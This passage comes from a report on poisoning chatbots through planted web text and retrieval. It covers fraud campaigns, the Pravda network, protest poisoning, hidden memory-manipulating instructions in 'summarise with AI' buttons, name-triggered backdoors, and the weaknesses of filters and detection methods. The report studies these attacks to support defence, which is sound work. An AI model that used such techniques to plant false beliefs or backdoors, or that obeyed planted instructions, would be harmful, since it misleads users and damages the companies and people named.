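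The researchers reported this to the companies involved. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected brands that the researchers contacted said it wasn't their responsibility, because nobody had broken into their systems.

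Globes describes the campaign as contaminating the databases that chatbots rely on, which could mean training data or retrieval. Retrieval is much more likely, because a fraudster wants customers to call now and would gain little from posting thousands of times a day to influence a model that might come out next year. AI answers kept drawing on archived copies of the posts after websites had deleted the originals, and those copies could later end up in a training corpus. But no one seems to have reported a model giving out one of the fake numbers with search switched off.

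*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how planted posts could affect AI research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The researchers put 176 questions on subjects such as antivirus software and restaurants to three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the same few pages often came up for different questions. The team altered the search results on their own system, adding a sentence that promoted something invented, and posted nothing online.

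With one altered page per question, the sentence reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the invented product or business. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent received the sentence. Agents that received the sentence recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's and Google's research agents without publishing false text on the live web, so the results may not carry over to those agents.

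After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying this. At least one forum changed its moderation. The team then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. The moderators' account is good evidence of real attempts, but it doesn't show that any attempt changed what a chatbot told its users.

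Members of r/poison, a protest forum on Reddit, temporarily changed an answer in a public search product. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that they posted false stories that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then gave this as fact to people who asked whether Trump was dead. The summary has apparently been correct since. AdNews writes that the model had absorbed the claim, which sounds like training, but retrieval explains both why the summary was repeating the claim within about ten weeks of the supposed death and why it later stopped.

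This happened even though Trump is among the most written-about people in the world. Very few honest pages would have mentioned Trump and rabies together, and journalists don't usually publish articles saying that a living president is alive.

In The National CIO Review's *Large Language Models Are Fueling a New Wave of Phishing Attacks*, Netcraft describes an attack on software developers. The attackers published a fake programming interface disguised as part of the blockchain Solana, with documentation and sample code to make it look genuine. At least five developers built it into live projects, some of which appeared to be the work of AI coding tools. It is not known how the fake interface reached these projects. The tools may have found it by searching, or the developers may have found it themselves. A model could in principle have learned it in training, but nobody has tested this.

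### The Pravda network

The longest-running dispute about chatbot poisoning concerns the Pravda network, a group of at least 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Targeting chatbots in this way became known as "LLM grooming".

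John Dougan, an American propagandist who runs pro-Kremlin websites from Moscow, said in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence that he intends to influence AI, but not that he has succeeded, since propagandists benefit from seeming influential.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Russian fake news network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

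Press coverage soon confused the two routes, training and retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has a headline about training, but it quotes a NewsGuard statement that refers to the "retrieved data" of chatbots. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles, so the chatbots had looked those articles up. The audit didn't test what the models repeated without search.

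Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

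In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims that journalists had debunked. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support a false claim.

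All 34 links came from the ten narrow questions. If the type of question had made no difference, about eight would have come from the other three. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids, because they would expect successful grooming to produce links across all kinds of questions. But planted training text should also have most effect where there is little genuine text to compete with it, so the pattern fits both explanations. The study is decent evidence that most users would seldom come across Pravda's claims, but it provides almost no evidence about what the models learned in training, because a link shows only what a chatbot retrieved.

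A data void does not rule out manipulation, since someone may fill it on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it unlikely for Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin stories in bulk whether or not Western media have covered them. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites, puts more weight on intent. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) argues that hostile states can create data voids as well as exploit them. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics with little mainstream coverage, and both repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

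Two other audits in 2026 found much lower rates. The British think tank Demos examined claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest audit. It used 6,000 questions, generated automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models.

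| Audit | Answers | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 15 false claims from Pravda | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | ten narrow claims and three well-known ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | claims from one sanctioned outlet | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | contested topics with little coverage | about 70% |
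| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | nearly 90,000 | propaganda themes and ordinary news | under 10%, and lower for ordinary news |

The audits used different models and different definitions of repeating a claim, but the choice of questions probably explains most of the difference in their results. GDI looked for gaps in coverage, while Greene and Shapiro included questions people ordinarily ask about the war, so both results can be right. In the preprint of their study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them in opaque ways and neglecting the randomness of answers. But their average is a poor guide for a firm like Marrowby, because almost any specific question about a small workshop falls into a data void.

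The language of the question can also matter. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest led to openly state-run media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. They didn't increase before the election. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources. A company that checks its reputation with chatbots only in English could miss a problem that its Russian-speaking customers see.

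A rise in false answers isn't evidence of poisoning either. NewsGuard's yearly audits include claims about companies and brands, and Cimpanu (2025), in *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year*, reports that the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 contained false claims. On that basis, nearly half of the increase came from answering more questions.

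It is still unknown whether Pravda has affected any model through training. Some developers guard against it, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers removed the network's domains from their training data. Even without such a filter, a model might see few distinct documents about any one claim. Pravda's 3.6 million articles far outnumber the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but many are copies of one another, which deduplication would remove, and they cover thousands of different stories.

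### Answers that training may have shaped

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, may be the best-known person whose reputation with chatbots suffered because of training data. In February 2023 he published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot, and many articles linked the two events. In August 2024 Roose reported that several companies' chatbots had become hostile when asked about him. Meta's Llama 3, for example, produced a long rant that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

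The models had probably learned from coverage that cast Roose as Sydney's enemy. If so, ordinary journalism accidentally had the effect that belief manipulation aims for, on someone who already had a long public record. But this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody published a comparison with other journalists, and a leading question can get a chatbot to rant about almost anyone. Roose later added flattering text to a personal website, and some chatbots soon became friendlier. That change must have come from retrieval, because the models had not been retrained.

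Research on Chinese state media provides much stronger evidence. In *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that open Chinese-language training sets contained large amounts of material from China's Publicity Department, which directs the country's media. Commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from this material at much higher rates than phrases from other documents, so their training data probably included it too. The models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

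That difference between languages could simply reflect what Chinese speakers write. The team therefore gave an openly available model extra training on state media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. This is the closest thing to a confirmed case, because text written to promote particular people and institutions reached training corpora and very probably changed what models say. But a government produced that text, on a scale few companies could match, and presumably wrote most of it for human readers. Only the developers of a commercial model can retrain it without the text to measure the effect.

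A hoax on the Chinese Wikipedia might allow a cleaner test. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov mention an editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for more than a decade, until 2022. Models trained on Wikipedia snapshots from those years would have learned from the fake articles. No genuine text exists about the invented people and battles, and the dates of the hoax are known. Researchers could ask older models about these people and battles with search switched off, but no published study seems to have done so.

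The DeepSeek case looks most like an attack on named organisations, because mentioning a name made a model write worse code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike ran the model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't have affected the results. Security flaws appeared in 19% of answers to ordinary coding requests, and in 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models nearly always complied.

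CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suspected that training the model to comply had given it negative associations with certain names, which unintentionally affected its code. The training data might also contain worse code from some regions than from others. Deliberate sabotage would produce a similar pattern, but raising the rate of insecure code by eight percentage points would be a clumsy form of sabotage.

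Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data. They can't search the data or train a version without the suspect parts. Turning off web search wouldn't help either, because the model had none in these tests. Nothing suggests that someone planted text on the web to cause the effect. Still, the tests show that a widely used model can respond differently to a request depending on who the code is for, and that it took a security company thousands of paired requests to measure the difference.

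### Who has a motive

Marketers promoting their own brands have the most obvious reason to influence chatbots. They call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation, an industry that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov put at more than $80 billion a year. Much of GEO is ordinary publicity, such as writing clear product pages that a chatbot can quote, but some is covert, such as posing as a customer to post recommendations on forums. The media researcher Robbie Ford told AdNews that this works much as the protesters' poisoning does, and that from another perspective "it might be a brand campaign".

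Established companies are buying into the market. In November 2025 Adobe agreed to pay $1.9 billion for Semrush, a search-marketing firm whose tools also track how brands appear in AI answers. Some sellers do more than publish text. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. The instructions told the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This technique changes the notes an assistant keeps about one user, rather than its training data or the pages it retrieves, but it shows that ordinary businesses will secretly manipulate AI assistants to be recommended.

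Governments also pay for this kind of work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. The Guardian linked it to an Israeli-funded effort to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. The column warns that text a chatbot takes in becomes part of the training data, and its source is lost. This would happen to the site's reports only if a developer later collected them for training.

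Protesters are the group most open about wanting to affect AI training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want future models to learn enough bad data to become useless. The forum r/poison attracted 46,000 followers within eight months. Protesters usually aim to damage AI in general rather than the companies mentioned in their false stories, but the posts can still harm whoever they name. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire, but quality filters recognise satire, such as a joke about a rabid vice president, less reliably than human readers do.

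Competitors, dissatisfied customers and former employees also have reasons to harm a particular firm, but no public case shows any of them trying to do so through training data. A rival who wants Marrowby's customers this season would do better to target the web pages a model retrieves when answering questions than the data used to train it.

Marketers may affect training more than anyone who sets out to poison it. A disguised advertisement can end up in a training corpus even if its author wrote it for search engines. Thousands of firms now continuously publish such text about themselves and their rivals. Parikh found that models already favour some brands without any known poisoning. As this material accumulates, it will become harder to tell whether a preference came from a campaign, honest reviews or the training process itself.

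## Defences in websites, crawlers and datasets

Planted text is easiest to deal with while it is still on a web page. A moderator can delete a false comment in seconds, but once a model has been trained on it, the developer may have to retrain the model to undo the effect. Website owners seldom consider AI training when they set up a comment section, though, and most of the defences proposed for developers have not been tested on a real corpus.

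### Moderation, logins and rate limits

If a site holds comments until a moderator approves them, a crawler that visits in the meantime won't collect them. Someone who runs a cycling forum may also recognise that a claim about Marrowby's brakes is false, which a program that scores writing quality can't detect. Moderation takes time, though, and many old blogs no longer have anyone to do it.

Rate limits stop one visitor from posting hundreds of comments on a site, but they do little against someone who leaves one comment on each of hundreds of sites, because no site's owner sees anything unusual. Spam filters that many sites share, such as Akismet on WordPress, are more likely to detect the pattern. Requiring an account makes posting slower, but most sites let anyone register.

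A few software makers could close many pages to anonymous comments by changing their default settings. Graf and colleagues found that WordPress ran on 85% of the pages with comments that they counted. If every WordPress site required an account to comment, the number of pages open to anonymous comments would fall by nearly four-fifths. Only about 6% of the pages with Facebook's comment system allowed anonymous comments. Graf and colleagues recommend logins, rate limits and better moderation tools, but they didn't measure how much planted text these would stop.

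Website owners can also keep comments visible to readers but away from crawlers, as Die Zeit does, so that only the article is available for training.

### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

A robots.txt file can set separate rules for each crawler. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, explain that the large AI companies give their crawlers different names for different jobs. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for search answers, so a site owner can refuse one and admit the other.

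Crawlers obey the file voluntarily. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests by Enze Liu and colleagues (2025) and by Kim and colleagues in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Other crawlers were less reliable, and Kim and colleagues found that compliance fell as the rules became stricter.

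Refusing GPTBot doesn't keep a page out of Common Crawl, whose crawler is CCBot. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Of the sites that refused AI crawlers by name, only 18% to 53%, depending on the country, also refused CCBot. Developers can still get the other sites' pages from Common Crawl.

Estimates of the share of sites that refuse AI crawlers range from under 1% to more than half, mainly because researchers study different kinds of site. The newest count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), covers the 10,000 most popular sites. HasData, a company that sells web data, compared popular sites with news publishers.

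| Count | Sites | What the sites refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000 | GPTBot | 16.8% |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | 6,368 of the top 10,000 | CCBot | 17.8% |
| HasData | top 10,000 | GPTBot | 7.9% |
| HasData | news publishers | GPTBot | 50.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | top million | GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | 3.4 million in five countries | AI training in any form | 0.7–3.8% |
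| Mehri and colleagues, October 2026 | 569 young software and finance companies | at least one training crawler | 3.2% |

AnswerIndex's and HasData's figures for the most popular sites differ by a factor of two, partly because AnswerIndex left out sites whose robots.txt it couldn't read. As a share of all 10,000 sites, its GPTBot figure would be 10.7%. It originally published 25.2% because it had counted sites that withheld their robots.txt as refusing all crawlers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of the sites it studied refused AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% refused all crawlers, which a search for AI crawlers' names would miss.

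Often the site's owner didn't choose to opt out. Lawenda found that one shop platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. By default, Shoptet adds a line to its shops telling AI developers not to train on their pages. Within a few weeks in August and September 2026, the line appeared on almost all of the shops Lawenda checked. Settings that platforms switched on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of their sites, compared with 2.1% at most for settings that owners had to switch on themselves. If Marrowby sold its bikes through a platform like Shoptet, its own accurate pages could drop out of future training sets without anyone at the workshop knowing.

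Some sites also block crawlers at the network level. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and can block a crawler regardless of robots.txt. Its *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced new defaults for domains that join from 15 September 2026, which block training crawlers on pages with adverts and allow search crawlers. Atalaya AI's *Cloudflare says allow, but AI crawlers are still blocked* describes these defaults as now in force.

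Blocking Googlebot to prevent training would also remove a site from Google's search results, because Google uses the crawler for both purposes. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting that lets sites admit such crawlers while asking their operators not to train on the pages. According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple honour the request, while Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending in September.

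Any of these methods keeps planted comments on a site away from the crawlers that comply. It also keeps away the article above them.

### Decoy pages

Another Cloudflare tool, *AI Labyrinth*, targets crawlers that ignore robots.txt. On a customer's pages, it adds links that human visitors can't see, with a tag telling crawlers not to follow them. A crawler that follows one anyway reaches decoy pages meant to waste its time. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Scraping the Web?*, a language model wrote these pages in advance on scientific subjects unrelated to the site. Cloudflare, quoted in The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*, says it uses decoys because blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then tries something else.

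Cloudflare's decoys are meant to be factual, so a model trained on them shouldn't learn anything false. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, instead lets website owners feed crawlers endless random babble to try to spoil models trained on it. This is a form of data poisoning, although quality filters catch babble more easily than other text. No published study seems to have measured how much of either kind of decoy text gets into training corpora.

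Decoys do little to protect a company's reputation. They don't remove a false story from a page, and crawlers that follow a site's rules never reach them.

### What happens when reliable sites refuse

If careful publishers disallow AI crawlers and careless ones don't, a larger share of the text available for training will come from careless publishers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared news sites that a rating organisation considered reputable with sites it considered sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

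Misinformation sites may be less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, perhaps because a hosting company blocks crawlers for them. In the same study, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused requests sent under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

Unlike Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied training data. They compared the parts of FineWeb from 2020 and 2025 crawls and found that the share of tokens from news sources rated highly factual had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused the fall. OpenAI only announced GPTBot in August 2023, so some of the fall may have happened before then for other reasons. Meanwhile, the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose, so a developer who tracked only quality scores would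 have seen an improvement.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested whether the missing text matters by training two models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on the same corpus without sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. They averaged 42.5 and 42.8 on ten general tests. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made no real difference. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish the news. The share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared in The New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

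The model trained without sites that refuse crawlers did worse on questions based on facts altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. If so, losing those articles could make poisoning more harmful to the organisations it targets. The evidence is weak, though, because they compared single training runs of a small model and nobody had poisoned the data.

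No one seems to have measured how the text about a particular company changes when reliable sites withdraw, which is the effect that matters most here. The simple model that copies frequencies shows what could happen. Suppose 50 honest pages discuss Marrowby's brakes, 25 of them on its own site, 15 in newspapers and magazines, and 10 on blogs. If the rival gets 10 false pages into a corpus, the model repeats the false claim with probability 10/60, or 17%. If Marrowby's shop platform and the publishers all refuse training crawlers, only the blogs are left and the probability rises to 10/20, or 50%, without any further action by the rival.

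Real losses would usually be smaller, since older copies stay in Common Crawl and other sites repeat the news. Most companies also seem to leave their own pages open to crawlers, judging by a sample from Mehri and colleagues, who studied only young, venture-backed firms and sell measurements of how brands appear in AI answers. Large developers can pay for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers admitted OpenAI's crawlers and refused everyone else's because of licensing deals. Smaller developers who can't afford such deals will have larger gaps in their data.

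A company that wants future models to describe it correctly should therefore be cautious about refusing training crawlers. It could refuse them on its comment pages but leave its manuals, safety notices and product pages open.

### Separating comments, weighting sources and comparing crawls

Graf and colleagues suggest three measures for developers, and haven't tested any of them.

One defence is to treat comments separately when extracting a page's text. A developer could drop them, which would remove most planted comments but also much useful discussion, especially on question-and-answer sites, where the comments are often the reason to read the page. A milder option is to run the filters on the comments alone. This would catch gibberish and crude spam that would otherwise pass along with a good article. Fluent false comments would still pass, and so would a false article on a site that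 the attacker owns.

Resiliparse and Trafilatura can already leave comments out, so this stricter defence would be easy to try. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without comments, so the loss of ability is unknown.

Graf and colleagues also propose provenance weighting, which gives text more or less influence depending on its source. They would give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. If such pages counted for a quarter as much as others, an attacker who relied on them would need about four times as many documents to plant a simple backdoor.

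The benefit is much less certain for false claims about small firms. Suppose k planted pages and m honest ones about Marrowby are all on open blogs and forums, and each gets the weight w. In the frequency model, the weight cancels out:

P(false claim) = wk / (wk + wm) = k / (k + m)

Weighting helps only if some of the honest text is on sites that keep their full weight, such as Marrowby's own. It does more for a big company with press coverage than for a workshop that people discuss mainly on forums.

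The closest test of provenance weighting used notes that an AI agent stores and looks up later, which is retrieval rather than training. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), 360 false notes made up 1.2% of an agent's memory and cut its accuracy on 120 questions to 30.0%, about a third of its level before the attack. Ranking trusted notes higher raised accuracy to only 31.7% at the software's default setting, but to 47.5% at a stronger one. In a second test, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%, even though about 19 in 20 of the notes marked as untrusted were honest. A program that screened the content of incoming notes rejected none of the 360 false ones. Weighting text by its source can therefore help where content screening fails, but the strength of the weighting has to be set correctly.

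In pretraining, some developers already use a cruder form of source weighting. TildeOpen LLM's developers gave the Pravda network's domains a weight of zero. A blocklist like that takes almost no effort to apply and works well against a network that researchers have already mapped, but it can't deal with a false comment on a respectable site. Ranking sites more broadly can make the model worse. In DCLM's experiments, a model trained on data filtered by PageRank performed slightly worse than one trained with no quality filter.

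Finally, Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This could catch a burst of comments about one company across many old pages. A similar comparison could reveal a lapsed domain whose new owner had replaced everything on it. But about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive had no earlier copy to compare with, and honest comments would also be treated as riskier when they first appeared.

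A developer could hold back new comments until a later crawl showed that they were still there. This would give moderators time to act, much like the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots, but the corpus would always be missing the latest discussion. The delay would not help on abandoned blogs, where nobody moderates the comments.

Graf and colleagues found that deduplicating whole documents doesn't stop planted comments. Deduplicating shorter passages would catch a comment repeated on a thousand pages, but it would also delete harmless repetition, such as slogans and standard warnings, and miss comments that make the same claim in different words.

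### Why filters miss a false claim about a company

Quality filters catch some poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden behaviour using specially constructed text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every planted text as low quality. However, they had not tried to make the text look natural.

Natural-looking poison is harder to filter out. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tested several kinds of filter, including a language model that judged each example's quality. Most of the filters found none of the poison, and the best one missed more than half of it. The test favoured the filters, because about 2% of the data was poisoned, far more than in any plausible attack on a pretraining corpus, and the researchers set the filters to flag about that share.

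The sentence "Marrowby's brakes fail on hills" is grammatical, relevant to cyclists and no different in style from a true complaint. To reject it, a program would need reliable information about Marrowby's brakes, and for a small firm that information may exist only on the firm's own site. Checking claims against other web pages would help only if honest people had written about the same subject.

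Even a very accurate filter for false claims about companies would flag far more honest documents than planted ones. Suppose a filter caught 99% of planted documents and wrongly flagged one honest document in a thousand. If a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, with 3.87 billion documents, contained 250 planted ones, the filter would flag 248 of them along with nearly 3.9 million honest documents. Only about one flagged document in 15,600 would be planted. No team could read them all, so the developer would have to delete all of the flagged documents or none.

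A filter that looks for damaging claims about companies would mostly remove honest complaints, safety warnings and investigative journalism. Losing 0.1% of a corpus this way would hardly affect a model's general ability, but if Marrowby's brakes really did fail, future models' answers would be less likely to mention the fault.

The filter also has to catch nearly all of the poison, because the attack depends on how many documents are left. If an attack fails when t or fewer planted documents remain, and N got as far as the filter, then the filter's recall (the share of planted documents it catches) must be at least:

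recall = 1 − t/N

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. A false claim about a firm that hardly anyone has written about might need far fewer documents to work. If five were harmless but six were enough, a filter would have to catch 98% of 250. Nobody has measured the threshold for a case like this.

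### Official guidance and what developers say

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published advice called *AI Data Security*. It tells organisations to record where their data comes from, use digital signatures to detect changes, and check files against cryptographic hashes. OWASP gives similar advice and also recommends that developers keep old versions of their datasets, vet data suppliers and watch for anomalies during training.

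Most of these defences protect data after collection, so they do not help if a page was already false when the crawler saved it. Developers also cannot vet everyone who wrote the billions of pages they use. However, if they record which pages went into a model, they can search those pages for the false claim after an attack and exclude the ones that contain it from future training.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in March 2025. It gives developers and regulators common definitions of data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors, and discusses the limits of known defences. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a minimum level of protection for models.

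The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general chatbot that recommends bicycles isn't high-risk merely because a bad answer could hurt a manufacturer. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but this requirement doesn't mention poisoned web text.

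Another part of the Act could make the problem slightly worse. Lawenda explains that it obliges developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs under EU copyright law. Developers who comply must therefore leave out reliable publishers that opt out, unless they can license the work. Lawenda adds that courts haven't settled whether a platform's default setting counts as the copyright holder's decision.

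AI companies publish little about checking pretraining data for poison. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, states that the company's crawler follows robots.txt and doesn't visit pages that require a login, and that the company cleaned its data with deduplication and classifiers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes filters for quality, personal information and harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. Neither card describes a check for planted claims about companies or people. The companies may do more than they publish, since details of a filter would help people evade it.

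In August 2025 Anthropic reported using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The resulting models' scores on questions about such weapons, measured above chance, fell by about a third, with little effect on other abilities. The classifier could recognise dangerous text by its subject, but filtering by subject would not separate a false story about Marrowby's brakes from an honest review, because both have the same subject.

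## Finding and containing poison in a trained model

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, which contain no record of which web pages influenced which answers. A developer who suspects that planted text got past the filters has to look for its effects in the model's answers or its internal workings.

Poison is harder to find when the trigger is a company's name. A monitoring program can flag an odd string of characters in a request, but not every mention of a company. The request looks ordinary, and the poisoned answer may be fluent and plausible. A tester who asks about a company other than the target will see nothing unusual.

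### Searching for an unknown trigger

*ToxScreen* tests detection methods on about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters that researchers backdoored on purpose. They added the poison during fine-tuning, usually as 10% of the examples. They assume a tester who can inspect the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison.

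In some of these models, any discussion of Elon Musk triggered hostility towards him. The researchers tested them on 60 prompts that named Musk and 100 control prompts that didn't. For each of six base models, the most successful version gave negative answers to between 55% and 100% of the prompts about Musk, and to at most 3% of the control prompts.

These attack success rates don't measure how often a tester would find the backdoor. A tester who thought to ask about Musk would notice it within a few questions, but a search for suspicious strings would miss it, which is why the paper calls this attack the stealthiest in the collection.

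The control prompts also can't show how precise the backdoor was. The judge counted only negative remarks about Musk, so prompts that never mentioned him would almost certainly score close to zero, even if the models also produced negative remarks about other executives. Another backdoor in the collection made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests.

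The best search method was brute force. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts and ranked the entries by how often the planted behaviour followed. Each search needs about 3.6 million answers from the model. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

This test was easier than a real search would be, because the list always contained the trigger. A list of random tokens would almost certainly not contain "Marrowby", which a model would probably split into several tokens. A tester could use a list of company names instead, but would have to choose which companies to include. Three automated methods that try to construct a trigger from scratch never found the planted one.

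The look-up also produced false alarms, because many strings can break a model's safeguards even though nobody planted them. In one 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained to label dangerous requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another test, the real trigger ranked 345th. The researchers removed most of the false alarms by looking inside the models, where real triggers suppressed the signal behind the model's normal response more strongly than accidental ones.

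One warning sign took less work to check. Models with planted attitudes scored up to 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, while their other test scores hardly changed. But a developer might take the higher score for an improvement. The rise is also visible only in comparison with an otherwise identical clean model, which the paper assumes the tester doesn't have.

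### Filters and audits against planted attitudes

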